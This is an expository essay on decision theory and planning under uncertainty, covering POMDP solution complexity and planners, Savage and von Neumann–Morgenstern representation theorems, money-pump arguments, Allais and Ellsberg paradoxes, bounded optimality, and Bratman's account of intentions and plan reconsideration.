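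Sometimes a single piece of information is useless but several together are valuable. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) describes a game in which one of two doors hides a prize worth 10 and the other hides a tiger. A player who meets the tiger loses 100. The player can give up 1 to listen for a growl, but hears it from the wrong side 15 per cent of the time.

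A player who starts from even odds and hears one growl from the left is 85 per cent sure that the tiger is behind the left door. Opening the right door would still have an expected utility of −6.5, so it is better to listen again. After two growls from the same side, the player is 97 per cent sure, and opening the other door has an expected utility of about 6.7. At the start, a player who looked only one growl ahead would see no point in listening, because one growl isn't enough to justify opening a door. The Bellman equation avoids this mistake by including the gain from further listening in the value of being 85 per cent sure. With three moves in all, the best plan is to listen twice, then open the opposite door if the growls agree or listen again if they don't, for an expected utility of about 2.7.

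People sometimes want to know things that make no difference to any choice. Ana might wonder whether the far café is open while sitting happily in the near one. The standard model can reward her for looking but not for being certain, because its rewards depend on the state and the action, not on her beliefs. Representing this kind of curiosity requires changing the model. However, an observer who sees Ana stop at the corner need not assume she is curious.

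### How hard it is to find the best policy

Ana's problem has only six plans, but the number of plans grows extremely fast with the number of moves. The tiger game has three actions and two observations, which allow 3 plans of one move, 27 of two, 2,187 of three and more than 14 million of four. Most of these plans are not the best at any belief, and a good algorithm can discard them early, though it cannot always discard enough of them.

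Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time when the agent can see the state, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They also proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the state is partly hidden and the number of steps is limited. A computer can solve this version with a polynomial amount of memory, but no known method always does so in polynomial time. Complexity theorists do not expect to find one, because it would make every problem in PSPACE solvable in polynomial time, including all the problems in NP.

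For this result, the size of the problem includes the number of steps, so planning for a thousand days is a larger problem than planning for ten. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* that, as far as they know, the exact difficulty is still unknown when the number of steps is written compactly in binary.

When the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can determine, for every POMDP, whether some policy achieves more than a given expected reward. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved this in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*. The result holds with or without discounting and answered a question that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had left open.

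With discounting, however, an algorithm can get as close to the best value as we like, because cutting the problem off after enough steps loses little. If every reward is between -10 and 10 and the discount is 0.95, everything after the first 200 steps changes the total by less than 0.01. The three researchers' longer paper, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003), extends undecidability to approximate solutions only for undiscounted rewards. Even with discounting, though, the algorithm may never settle which side of a threshold the exact best value falls on.

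Limiting the agent's memory doesn't make planning easy either. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, review results showing that finding even the best policy that looks only at the current observation, as the forgetful pig breeder does, is NP-hard. They distinguish the curse of history, in which the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, from the curse of dimensionality, in which the number of belief states grows rapidly with the number of possible states of the world. If we round every probability to the nearest tenth, there are 11 belief states for two possible states of the world, about 92,000 for ten, and 20 million for twenty.

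These results concern the hardest cases, which some natural conditions rule out. Golowich and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* that near-optimal planning takes only quasipolynomial time when different beliefs about the state always lead to sufficiently different expectations about what the agent will observe. Quasipolynomial time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, but far more slowly than exponential time.

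Dobson and colleagues need only a weaker condition, which is that a guess based on a single observation has at least some fixed probability of being right, whatever the state is. The view from Ana's corner meets this condition, because guessing "open" when the windows are lit and "closed" when they are dark is right at least 80 per cent of the time, whether the true state is open or closed. If the agent gets observations like this at every step, at least one recent guess was almost certainly correct. The agent doesn't know which one, but a planner can keep track of the possibilities without storing the whole history.

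### What current planners can handle

Most practical methods do not guarantee finding the best policy quickly. Some compute values for only a selection of belief states. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025) explains that the widely used planners HSVI and SARSOP look for belief states that an agent following a good policy would reach. SARSOP also calculates upper and lower bounds on the value of the best policy, so the user can see how much a better policy could still gain.

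QMDP, an approximation that needs less computation, assumes that the agent will know the state after her next action. In Ana's case, QMDP would give looking a value of 6.3, since she would then go to the right café every time. But it would give the same value to standing at the corner with her eyes shut, if that carried the same penalty. It gives no value to information because it assumes that the uncertainty will disappear whatever she does.

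Online planners work out what to do next while the agent is acting. They draw possible states from the current belief, simulate what might follow from different actions, and average the results. According to *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026), the error in this average shrinks with the square root of the number of simulations, so halving the error takes four times as many.

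Even so, some of these planners can now handle very large problems. Hoerger and colleagues' planner runs tens of thousands of simulations at once on a laptop's graphics processor. In one test, a robot crosses a partly unknown map with 169 × 2¹²⁴ possible states, or roughly 4 followed by 39 zeros. With at most a second of planning per step, the robot reached its goal in 94 per cent of 200 runs, compared with 21 per cent for POMCP, a standard online planner from 2010. The new planner also handled a version of the rock problem with 3,025 possible actions at each step.

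Liang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Think Fast and Far*, write that existing online planners tend to do badly when they have to look more than about 15 steps ahead. Their method plans with whole sequences of moves, which it gets from a fast route-finder that ignores uncertainty. They tested it on problems requiring up to 3,000 steps of lookahead. In a maze where the robot could tell its position only near landmarks, the method got the robot to the goal in 80 to 90 per cent of 30 runs, depending on how it chose places to head for, while POMCP, an existing online planner, never did. A robot that only followed the route-finder's suggestions reached the goal about half the time, so the routes themselves account for some of the success. The method also solves a slightly altered problem, which adds a penalty for straying too far from those suggestions, so its solution may not be the best one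 for the original problem.

*Belief-State Engine* (2026) points out that SARSOP, QMDP and POMCP need the transition and observation probabilities in advance, or at least a simulator that follows them. The planners of Hoerger and Liang also rely on a simulator. In Ana's case, all these planners can compute whether she should stop at the corner, but only after someone specifies how often the staff leave the lights on.

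## What does the model assume about rationality?

So far we have assumed Ana's numbers and the rule that she should average them. Decision theorists derive both from something simpler, a person's preferences between options. The derivation works only if those preferences are coherent, and a POMDP assumes much more about how the person thinks.

### From preferences to numbers

A representation theorem shows that if someone's preferences obey certain axioms, there are probabilities and utilities for which she prefers one option to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. Leonard Savage published the best-known one in 1954. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out his six axioms, four of which matter most here.

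Ana's preferences must be complete, meaning that for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. They must also be transitive, meaning that if she likes *b* at least as much as *a*, and *c* at least as much as *b*, she likes *c* at least as much as *a*. Savage adds the sure-thing principle, which says that when two options have the same outcome in some state, that state should not affect her choice between them. If rain would soak Ana equally on either walk, she should choose between them by what happens if it stays dry, however much she hates getting soaked.

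The other two axioms separate belief from desire. An outcome must be worth the same to Ana in every state, so its description has to include everything she cares about. For example, "lemonade on a hot day" and "lemonade on a cold day" are different outcomes. The size of a prize must not affect which event she would rather bet on. If she would rather bet on the far café being open than on a coin landing heads when the prize is a free coffee, she must prefer the same bet when the prize is a holiday.

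An observer can then work out Ana's beliefs from her bets. Suppose she can choose between winning a prize if the far café is open and winning it if someone draws a winning ticket from a hundred. If she is indifferent when 60 of the tickets win, her probability that the café is open is 0.6. Savage's remaining, more technical axioms ensure that she is not indifferent between all options, and that there are enough unlikely events, such as particular long runs of coin tosses, to measure her beliefs exactly.

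Utilities come from a similar comparison, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in a 1944 theorem. Suppose Ana is indifferent between the near café and a lottery with a 0.7 chance of finding the far café open and a 0.3 chance of finding it closed. The near café is then seven tenths of the way up a scale from the worst of the three outcomes to the best. It is worth 5 if the scale runs from −2 to 8 and 0.7 if the scale runs from 0 to 1, and Ana's choices are the same on both scales. Only the relative distances between her utilities are meaningful, so we cannot compare her 5 with somebody else's.

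Von Neumann and Morgenstern specify the probabilities of their lotteries in advance, so their theorem measures only desire, whereas Savage's derives belief and desire together. Their counterpart of Savage's sure-thing principle is independence. If Ana prefers one lottery to another, she must keep that preference when we mix both with the same chance of some third prize. They also assume continuity, which implies that she would accept a small enough risk of any outcome, however bad, for a modest gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the many people who say they would never risk their lives for $10 would still cross a road to pick up a $10 note.

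Savage derives more from preferences, but his theory also requires Ana to have more of them. She has to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including one in which she drinks the far café's coffee at its tables while it is closed. The states must also be independent of what she does. A smoker deciding whether to quit cannot use "I live to 80" as a state, because quitting makes it more likely.

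Richard Jeffrey's theory of 1965 avoids both problems. In Jeffrey's theory, beliefs and desires are both about propositions, some of which describe the agent's own actions. The desirability of a proposition *A* is an average over the different ways *A*₁, *A*₂, … in which it might come true:

Des(A) = Σᵢ Des(Aᵢ) × P(Aᵢ | A)

Because the probabilities are conditional on *A*, the smoker can treat her life expectancy as depending on whether she quits. The disadvantage is that preferences no longer determine a single set of beliefs. Two probability functions can represent the same preferences but differ on which of two events is more likely. Economists, who have traditionally wanted to infer people's beliefs from their choices, have largely ignored the theory. Jeffrey also admitted that one of his axioms "is there because we need it".

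### Why preferences should be coherent

One well-known defence of the axioms is that people who break them can end up paying for nothing. In an example from Gustafsson (2022), *Money-Pump Arguments*, a coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When she cannot taste a difference, she prefers less sugar. But she can tell one lump from three, and prefers three because she has a sweet tooth. She therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

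Suppose she has a cup with one lump. A trader offers her three lumps for it, and she accepts. He then offers two lumps for the three, and she accepts. He then offers one lump for the two if she adds a penny, and she accepts that too. She now has the cup she started with and a penny less, and the trader can start again. Philosophers call someone in her position a money pump.

The main reply is that if she knows all three offers in advance, she can reason backwards from the last one. She would pay the penny at the end, so swapping three lumps for two would leave her with one lump and a penny less. She prefers three lumps to that, so she accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and drinks her coffee with three lumps, having paid nothing.

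Gustafsson accepts this reply and changes the offers. The drinker again has a cup with one lump, but now she can immediately pay a penny to keep it. If she refuses, the trader offers her two lumps, and if she refuses those, three. Accepting any of these offers ends the trading. At the last offer she would take three lumps, so when he offers two, she is choosing between two and three, and she would take two. At the start, then, she is choosing between one lump for a penny and two lumps for nothing, and she pays the penny. This time her foresight leads her to lose money, although she could have kept her cup for free by refusing everything.

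She could still escape by resolving at the start to refuse every offer and sticking to it. Gustafsson assumes that only what lies ahead should affect a choice, so an earlier resolution carries no weight. A policy based on belief states works the same way, so anyone who thinks intentions should carry weight has a reason to doubt both.

The Dutch book is a similar argument about belief. Suppose Ana assigns a probability of 0.6 to the far café being open and 0.6 to it being closed, and will pay 0.6 for a bet on either that returns 1 if she is right. If she buys both bets, she spends 1.2 and gets back 1 whether the café is open or closed. If her probabilities added up to 1, the two bets would cost what they return. The sure loss is a symptom of Ana valuing a certain payment of 1 at 1.2 when it is offered in two parts, and that fault remains even if she doesn't care to bet.

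### Choices that break the axioms

In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais devised two pairs of lotteries in which many people's choices violate independence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one of a hundred tickets.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A, risky | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Pair A, safe | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
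| Pair B, risky | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Pair B, safer | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people choose the safe lottery in pair A and the risky one in pair B. In pair A, they choose safety because they do not want to leave with nothing when they could have had $2,400 for certain. In pair B, they will probably leave with nothing anyway, so one more chance in a hundred of that seems worth accepting for a bigger prize.

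No utilities fit both choices. Within each pair, the two lotteries give the same prize for tickets 35 to 100, so those tickets cancel out. If $0 has a utility of 0, choosing the safe lottery in pair A implies that 0.34 × U($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × U($2,500). Choosing the risky lottery in pair B implies that it is smaller.

One way to save the axiom is to redescribe the outcomes. Getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 may bring regret, which would make it worse than simply getting nothing. But if every such difference creates a new outcome, no choice could violate the axiom. To avoid this, Gustafsson treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational not to be indifferent between them. We would then need a view about which preferences are rational before applying the theory, even though the formula was supposed to work without one.

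Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example concerns belief. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather win $100 for drawing a red ball than for drawing a black one, but would rather win it for "black or yellow" than for "red or yellow". If they assigned probabilities to the colours, the first preference would mean that red was more likely than black. The second would mean that black was more likely than red, since yellow wins in both bets. They seem to prefer bets whose chances they know, which are 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for "black or yellow". The prize is always the same, but no probabilities fit both preferences. This differs from Allais's lotteries, where the chances are given and no utilities fit.

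Other people have no preference to represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether everyone can compare making two more people literate with enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty. Someone who can't compare them is not necessarily indifferent. An indifferent person would prefer the literacy option if it made a third person literate, but often the extra person makes no difference. Ana would be in a similar position if she could say only that the far café's probability of being open was between 0.6 and 0.8. Its expected utility would then be between 4 and 6, so she couldn't rank it above or below the near café, whose expected utility is 5.

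Economists who define preference as whatever a person chooses get completeness automatically, since Ana will choose something. But then her preference cannot explain her choice, because the two are the same thing. Most decision theorists follow Jeffrey and require only that she could fill the gaps in her preferences without violating the other axioms. Gustafsson is stricter and holds that money pumps support completeness as well as transitivity and independence, though for continuity he finds only something close to a money pump.

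### Representing a maximiser and being one

If Ana's preferences obey every axiom, Savage's theorem gives her a single probability function, but only among representations that use probabilities and expected utility. Lyle Zynda pointed out in 2000 that other numbers, combined by a different rule, fit the same preferences equally well. Elliott's *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* builds on Zynda's example and adds several others. Here are three of these alternatives with Ana's numbers.

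| Representation | Belief in "open" | Belief in "closed" | Rule | Near café | Far café |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.6 | 0.4 | Weight utilities by belief | 5 | 4 |
| Zynda's | 6.4 | 4.6 | Subtract 1 from each belief, then weight | 45 | 36 |
| Risk-weighted | 0.77 | 0.63 | Square the belief in the better outcome; the worse outcome gets the remaining weight | 5 | 4 |
| State-dependent | 0.5 | 0.5 | Weight by belief, but everything matters 1.2 times as much if the café is open and 0.8 times as much if it is closed | 5 | 4 |

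All the rows rank the cafés in the same order, and would do the same for any other options, so we cannot tell from Ana's choices which row describes her.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that we can represent a thing as something it is not, as when we represent a cash machine as a bank clerk who never tires. In their example, Sherlock Holmes, a perfect maximiser, gets a blow on the head that gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet he still prefers to keep her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, although these no longer match his beliefs and desires.

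Meacham and Weisberg argue that we can't rule this out by saying that beliefs and desires just are whatever the theorem extracts from preferences. If that is a claim about real people, the evidence is against it, because people break the axioms and rival theories such as cumulative prospect theory predict their choices better. If it is a definition, then anyone who breaks the axioms has no beliefs or desires. Everyone else maximises expected utility automatically, so there would be no point in advising people to do it.

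David Christensen replies that the link between belief and preference is a norm. Someone who is more confident of one event than another *ought* to prefer betting on it, even if she doesn't. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this still doesn't require probabilities, because the same bets come out as preferable under any numbers that put the events in the same order. For example, replacing each probability *p* with 1/(1 − *p*) − 2 turns Ana's 0.6 into 0.5 and her 0.4 into −0.33. Zynda's own response was that only the order is real. But then we could not say that Ana thinks one thing *much* more likely than another, or that she is more confident than her friend.

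Elliott's answer seems the most promising. He compares belief with length. We usually add lengths, but we could assign 10 to a one-metre rod and 100 to a two-metre rod, and multiply. Laid end to end, the rods would measure 1,000, the number for three metres. This changes the notation but not the lengths. Elliott argues that Zynda's row likewise describes the same beliefs as the standard one.

The other two rows still describe different psychologies. In the risk-weighted row, Ana is more confident that the café is open and also more cautious. In the state-dependent row, she has no idea whether it is open and cares more about what happens if it is. We would need evidence other than her choices to tell these apart. The theorem yields the standard row only because Savage's framework excludes attitudes to risk and gives each outcome the same value in every state.

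In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran (2014) takes probabilities and utilities as given rather than deriving beliefs from preferences. He justifies a version of the usual rule from dominance, the principle that one should prefer an option that turns out better whatever the state. Separate arguments can then defend the probabilities, such as James Joyce's argument that they bring beliefs closer to the truth. On this approach, Ana's 0.6 represents her opinion about the café, and her preferences ought to follow from it.

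### What a POMDP adds

Even an agent with coherent preferences may not fit a POMDP, because the model also requires a complete list of possible states. Suppose the far café has become a laundrette, a possibility Ana has never considered. When she sees lights in the windows, the model raises her probability of "open" to 0.871, because the only alternative listed is "closed". Adding "laundrette" with a probability of 0 would not help, since Bayes' rule never raises a probability from 0. People often think of new possibilities, but the update formula cannot add them to the list.

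The agent also needs to know how reliable her observations are. People who try to spot liars by watching them are right only about 54 per cent of the time, yet many treat a nervous manner as strong evidence. The axioms allow this, since someone can be coherent and still badly mistaken about what nervousness indicates.

People given the right probabilities may still combine them badly. In 1982 David Eddy reported how doctors interpreted a positive mammogram when 1 per cent of the women tested had cancer. The test detected 79 per cent of cancers and gave a false alarm for 9.6 per cent of healthy women. Bayes' rule gives a probability of cancer of 0.0079/(0.0079 + 0.0950), or about 8 per cent. Most of the doctors estimated about 75 per cent, as if the test's accuracy were the probability of cancer.

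The reward function is supposed to stay fixed while the agent learns. Meacham and Weisberg observe that many people would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, though both trips save $10. Psychologists have also found that people will choose a likely small win over an unlikely large one, then put a higher price on the large one. We could always invent a utility for bargains, or say that a dieter's utilities change whenever a cake appears. But Meacham and Weisberg object that utility would then be only what is left of preference after we remove belief, and nobody could fail to maximise it.

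### Beliefs that wishes do not affect

The formula for updating beliefs in a POMDP contains no rewards. Any belief state can be combined with any reward function, and Elliott takes the independence of belief and desire to be this free recombination. If Ana sees dark windows at the far café, her probability that it is open should fall to 0.158, whether she loves or hates its coffee. Football supporters who overrate their own team's chances break this rule, as do smokers who doubt the evidence about smoking because they don't want to quit.

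Fear can interfere after a belief has formed. Meacham and Weisberg mention people who know that cockroaches are harmless but would rather leave the room than brush one off the desk. Their belief is correct, but it doesn't have its usual effect on what they do.

The separation is not as tidy even for ideal agents. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) studies agents whose goal is to make some event happen at least once, and who may not notice when it has. Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that an agent has already succeeded and is now in a place where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise it has not yet succeeded, and only action B would bring success. The agent cannot tell which situation it is in. It should do B, because its action matters only if it has not yet succeeded. An observer who judged by its behaviour alone might think it was sure that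 it had not yet succeeded.

McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer can always describe such an agent's beliefs as following Bayes' rule with the extra assumption that the agent has not yet reached its goal. They call this "value-laden filtering". If we redescribe the environment so that only the first success counts, Bayes' rule works without this assumption. Whether an agent's beliefs look independent of its goals can therefore depend on how the observer specifies the goal.

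### Knowing everything that follows

The model's most demanding assumption is that thinking takes no time or effort. It assumes that an agent has the best policy for her problem, though no known method can always find that policy in polynomial time. It also assumes that she believes every logical consequence of her beliefs, which philosophers call logical omniscience.

McGregor and colleagues give the example of someone who believes that there are seven biscuits in a jar but not that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. This is impossible in the formal model, which assigns probabilities to states of the world and treats a belief as being about the set of states in which it is true. There are seven biscuits in exactly the states where the square of their number is 49, so both beliefs must have the same probability.

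The mistake hardly matters with seven biscuits, but suppose Ana knows there are 8,051. According to the model, she also knows that 83 people could share them equally, because 8,051 is 83 × 97. Most people would have to work this out, and the model doesn't represent that work. In a POMDP, Ana learns by observing something that is more likely in some states than in others. The answer to a calculation is the same in every state, so doing the calculation always has zero value in the model.

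The same assumption applies to how choices are described. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory*, a core principle is that logically equivalent descriptions should not change anyone's preferences, though people often violate it. In a case from Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, you receive $300 and then choose between another $100 for certain and an even chance of $200 or nothing. In a second version, you receive $500 and choose between giving back $100 for certain and an even chance of giving back $200 or nothing. Both versions offer $400 for certain or an even chance of $300 or $500. Most people take the certain amount in the first version and gamble in the second.

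### Three ways to repair the model

The smallest repair is softmax choice, which keeps the beliefs, the utilities and the formula for expected utility, and changes only the last step. The probability of choosing an action *a* is

P(a) = exp(β EU(a)) / Σₓ exp(β EU(x))

where *x* runs over all the available actions and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better one. With β = 1, Ana goes to the near café 73 per cent of the time. With β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option. Because exponentials are never negative, the rule also works when expected utilities are below zero.

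Softmax can still mispredict choices. In both pairs of Allais's lotteries, the expected utility of the safe option minus that of the risky one is 0.34 × U($2,400) − 0.33 × U($2,500). Softmax therefore predicts that the same proportion of people will choose the safer option in each pair, even if their utilities differ. A majority choosing the safer option in pair A and the riskier one in pair B contradicts this prediction for any value of β. Softmax allows for random errors, but these choices depart from the model systematically.

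Bounded optimality, which Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian defined precisely in 1995, stops asking for the best action. It asks for the best program that a given machine can run:

l* = argmaxₗ V(l, M, E)

Here *l* runs over the programs that the machine *M* can execute, and *V* is the expected utility of running *l* on *M* in the environments *E*. Stopping at the corner to look raises Ana's expected utility from 5 to 5.56. If working this out took time and effort worth 0.6, a program that just sends her to the near café would be better. Ana doesn't have to calculate whether calculating is worthwhile, because the designer (or evolution, or habit) has to find a good program.

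This keeps utilities and maximisation but may lose orderly beliefs. In a well-known puzzle, an absent-minded driver passes two exits that look identical and can't remember whether he has already passed one. The first exit is worth 0, the second is worth 4, and missing both is worth 1. If he always turns off, he gets 0, and if he never does, he gets 1. His best policy is to drive on with probability 2/3 at each exit, which gives him 4/3 on average. An agent with a full memory never needs to randomise like this. McGregor and colleagues analyse a version of the puzzle and find that the best policy doesn't fit any attribution of beliefs that update by value-laden filtering.

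Resource-rational analysis uses a similar idea to explain human thinking. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths describe it as looking for the mental strategy that maximises the expected utility of the resulting choice minus a penalty for the thinking required. Suppose that the mushroom described earlier is safe with probability 0.97. Eating it still has an expected utility of −2.03, compared with −1 for going hungry. Someone who can imagine only three outcomes, each drawn at random according to its probability, will overlook death 91 per cent of the time and eat the mushroom. They would choose better if death came to mind more often than its probability warrants. In 2018 Lieder, Griffiths and Ming Hsu used this reasoning to explain why people overestimate how often extreme events happen. The revised model therefore predicts a bias that is inconsistent with the original one.

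Researchers can test either of these repairs only if they specify the limits in advance. Otherwise, they can explain any odd behaviour by adding a penalty that makes it optimal. Calling a behaviour optimal means little without such restrictions, because McGregor and colleagues proved that any deterministic behaviour is the only optimal one for some combination of goal and beliefs. The agent need only believe that the slightest departure from that behaviour would make success impossible. An experimenter can give the theory a chance to fail by measuring how long a calculation takes people, setting the penalty for it accordingly, and then predicting how their choices will change when they have less time or more at stake.

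All three repairs still compare single actions or whole programs by their expected utility. Pollock argues in *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents* that a realistic agent should choose actions by choosing plans that include them, and that it cannot aim to find the best plan.

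## Does a rational agent need intentions as well as beliefs and desires?

If a realistic agent has to choose whole plans, as Pollock argues, it also has to decide how long to stick to them. Neither expected utility nor a POMDP includes anything like sticking to a plan. Many philosophers thought nothing was missing, because they took an intention to be just a desire combined with a belief. Bratman disagreed, and his case is strong for people, who have little time to think, but weaker for an agent that can think for as long as it likes without penalty.

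### Intention as desire plus belief

Suppose someone raises her arm to hail a taxi. Davidson argued in 1963 that saying she did it with the intention of hailing a taxi means only that she wanted a taxi, thought raising her arm would get one, and raised it for that reason. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, calls this a "glue theory" because it treats intention as the way actions, desires and beliefs are joined.

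The theory has more trouble with intentions for the future. Someone may intend to write a book review before opening the book, when there is no action yet for the desire and belief to explain. Davidson accepted this in 1978 and identified an intention with an unconditional judgement that the action is desirable. Others, such as Sinhababu (2013) in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, have kept closer to his first view. The nearest equivalent in the formal model is that Ana intends to go to the near café if going there has the highest expected utility.

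Ties are a problem for all these proposals. Suppose that two streets to the near café are equally good, and Ana decides on the one by the river. Her probabilities and utilities haven't changed, but she has settled which street to take. Bratman used cases like this against Davidson. If intending to take the river street means judging it better than the alternatives, she can't intend to take it, and if it means judging it no worse, she intends to take both streets.

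A rational agent's intentions, unlike its desires, must also be consistent with one another and with its beliefs. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) says that he might want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that he can't do both. Wanting both is not irrational, but intending both would be. He says this is because intentions belong to plans, and a plan is useful for coordinating what we do only if we could carry out all of it in the world as we believe it to be.

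One of Bratman's own examples complicates this demand for consistency. An ambidextrous man plays two video games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target in each. He knows that the machines are linked and will shut down if he is about to hit both targets. Hitting either one earns a reward, and both are difficult, so it makes sense to try for both. If he hits the first target through skill, he surely hits it intentionally. If that means he intends to hit it, he must also intend to hit the other, since he is trying equally hard. But then his intentions are inconsistent with his beliefs, although he has done nothing irrational.

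Bratman concluded that we can do something intentionally without intending to do it, and that the man intended only to try. Hugh McCann held that the man did intend to hit each target, and that the demand for consistency among intentions can sometimes be outweighed. If McCann is right, intention and desire differ less sharply than Bratman thought, but they still differ, because intending two incompatible things requires a special reason and wanting them does not.

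### What plans do

Bratman and two artificial intelligence researchers, David Israel and Martha Pollack, worked out how a machine might use plans. Their paper, *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), gives an agent's plans three roles in her later reasoning. Suppose that Ana has decided to be at the near café at ten. Her plan gives her a new problem to solve, which is how to get there by ten. It also rules out incompatible options, such as a haircut at the same time. Finally, it lets her assume in other decisions that she will be at the café at ten, so if the library is next door to it, she can put off returning a book until then.

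Plans are usually partial. Ana may have plans for ten and for noon but not for the time between, and she may settle on an end while leaving the means open. The world might change before she acts, so working out every detail in advance would often waste time. Leaving details open also affects which plans conflict. In an example from Bratman and colleagues, a plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not with a plan simply to buy the book, because one could use a credit card. As the time to act approaches, though, the agent has to fill in enough of the means to carry out the plan.

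A plan can do all this only if it is fairly stable. If Ana kept reconsidering whether to go to the near café, she would gain little by having decided. But she decided with incomplete information, so she should still be able to change her plan.

The 1988 design is meant to balance the two. It stores the agent's beliefs, desires and adopted plans, together with a library of recipes, which are beliefs about what various actions would achieve. One component generates ways to complete existing plans, and another generates new options when the agent notices a change in its surroundings. A compatibility filter then removes any of these options that conflict with existing plans. The agent weighs the remaining options based on its beliefs and desires, and adds its choice to its plans.

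The filter must take much less computation than weighing the options, or there would be no point in having it. It might check only whether an option overlaps with a planned action in time and place. Such a filter will sometimes let through an option that is incompatible with the agent's plans, or block one that is compatible.

An override mechanism operates alongside the filter. It is a set of conditions under which the agent considers an option even though it conflicts with an existing intention. When one of these conditions holds, the agent reconsiders that intention, and may decide to keep it. Bratman and colleagues distinguish five situations, and use Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment, to illustrate the four in which an option conflicts with an intention. Rosie sets off to repair a terminal by replacing its picture tube, and brings a new tube along.

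| Situation | Option compatible with the plan? | Override triggered? | Effect of deliberation | What Rosie finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Changes the plan | Someone has turned the contrast off, and turning it up will fix the display |
| 2 | No | Yes | Leaves the plan as it was | The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon |
| 3 | No | No | Would have left the plan as it was | A different spare tube, worse than the one Rosie brought |
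| 4 | No | No | Would have changed the plan | A different spare tube, slightly better than the one Rosie brought |
| 5 | Yes | Not needed | Weighs the option in the usual way | – |

The table leaves out the time that deliberation takes. Turning up the contrast saves enough trouble to make reconsidering worthwhile. But if repairing the old tube were only slightly better than replacing it, working this out could take more time than it saved. Similarly, Rosie is wrong to ignore the slightly better spare only if she could have compared the two tubes quickly. Bratman and colleagues call an agent *cautious* when it reconsiders and *bold* when it doesn't, and each approach is sometimes the better one.

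No override mechanism can get every case right. If an agent reconsidered only when this would lead to a worthwhile change, it might as well adopt the new option immediately, because the override would already have determined that the option was better. The designer has to accept that the agent will sometimes reconsider needlessly and sometimes miss a worthwhile change. If tubes are very expensive, Rosie should usually reconsider replacing one, and if two spares are almost the same, it should usually ignore the difference.

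Bratman and colleagues did not specify what should trigger the override. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, considers comparing the overall desirability of the new option and the current plan, but objects that this would be almost as much work as deliberating. He proposes that an agent should reconsider when an incompatible option is good enough in some respect that takes little or no effort to check.

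For example, suppose Ana always sets out for the near café, and reconsidering takes time that she values at 0.8. On each of ten mornings, she gets news about the far one. Once, a friend tells her that it is definitely open, so switching would gain her 3. Four times, the news raises her probability that it is open to 0.75, and switching would gain her 0.5. The other five times, switching would gain her nothing. If she reconsidered every morning, she would gain 5 but lose time worth 8, so she would do better never to reconsider. If she reconsidered only when someone told her outright that the café was open, she would gain 2.2 overall.

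### Why an ideal agent seems not to need intentions

Now suppose that thinking takes Ana no time or effort, her preferences satisfy the axioms and don't change, and she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. She plans to stop at the corner, then go to the far café if its windows are lit and to the near one if they are dark. When she gets there and sees lights, she could ignore her plan and recalculate. The far café is now worth 6.71 and the near one 5, so she would still go to the far café, as planned.

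This holds for any such agent. The Bellman equation calculates the value of each action on the assumption that the agent will choose as well as possible afterwards, so the best plan contains only choices that she would still make when the time came. Sticking to a plan therefore never does better than recalculating, and commitment seems to serve no purpose.

Bratman and colleagues largely concede this, allowing that choosing by expected utility at every moment may be a plausible model of an agent with unlimited resources. Cariani notes that a machine with more than enough computing power for its task does not need a separate filter. In a Stockholm University colloquium abstract, Sergio Tenenbaum points out that Bratman's argument depends on our limited rationality, and so is not mainly an argument against explaining action by belief and desire. In *Minimalism about Intention*, he holds that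 actions rather than intentions should have the main role in a theory of practical rationality.

However, the argument that commitment serves no purpose assumes that thinking takes no time or effort, that Ana's preferences are complete and never change, and that what she is going to do affects her only once she does it. None of these assumptions is always true of people.

### When commitment pays

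Bratman's main reply is that we are not "frictionless deliberators". While we think, we can't do much else, and the situation may change. Reconsidering an intention also takes more work as we build other plans on it. If Ana gives up the near café after arranging her library visit around it, she has to rearrange the visit too.

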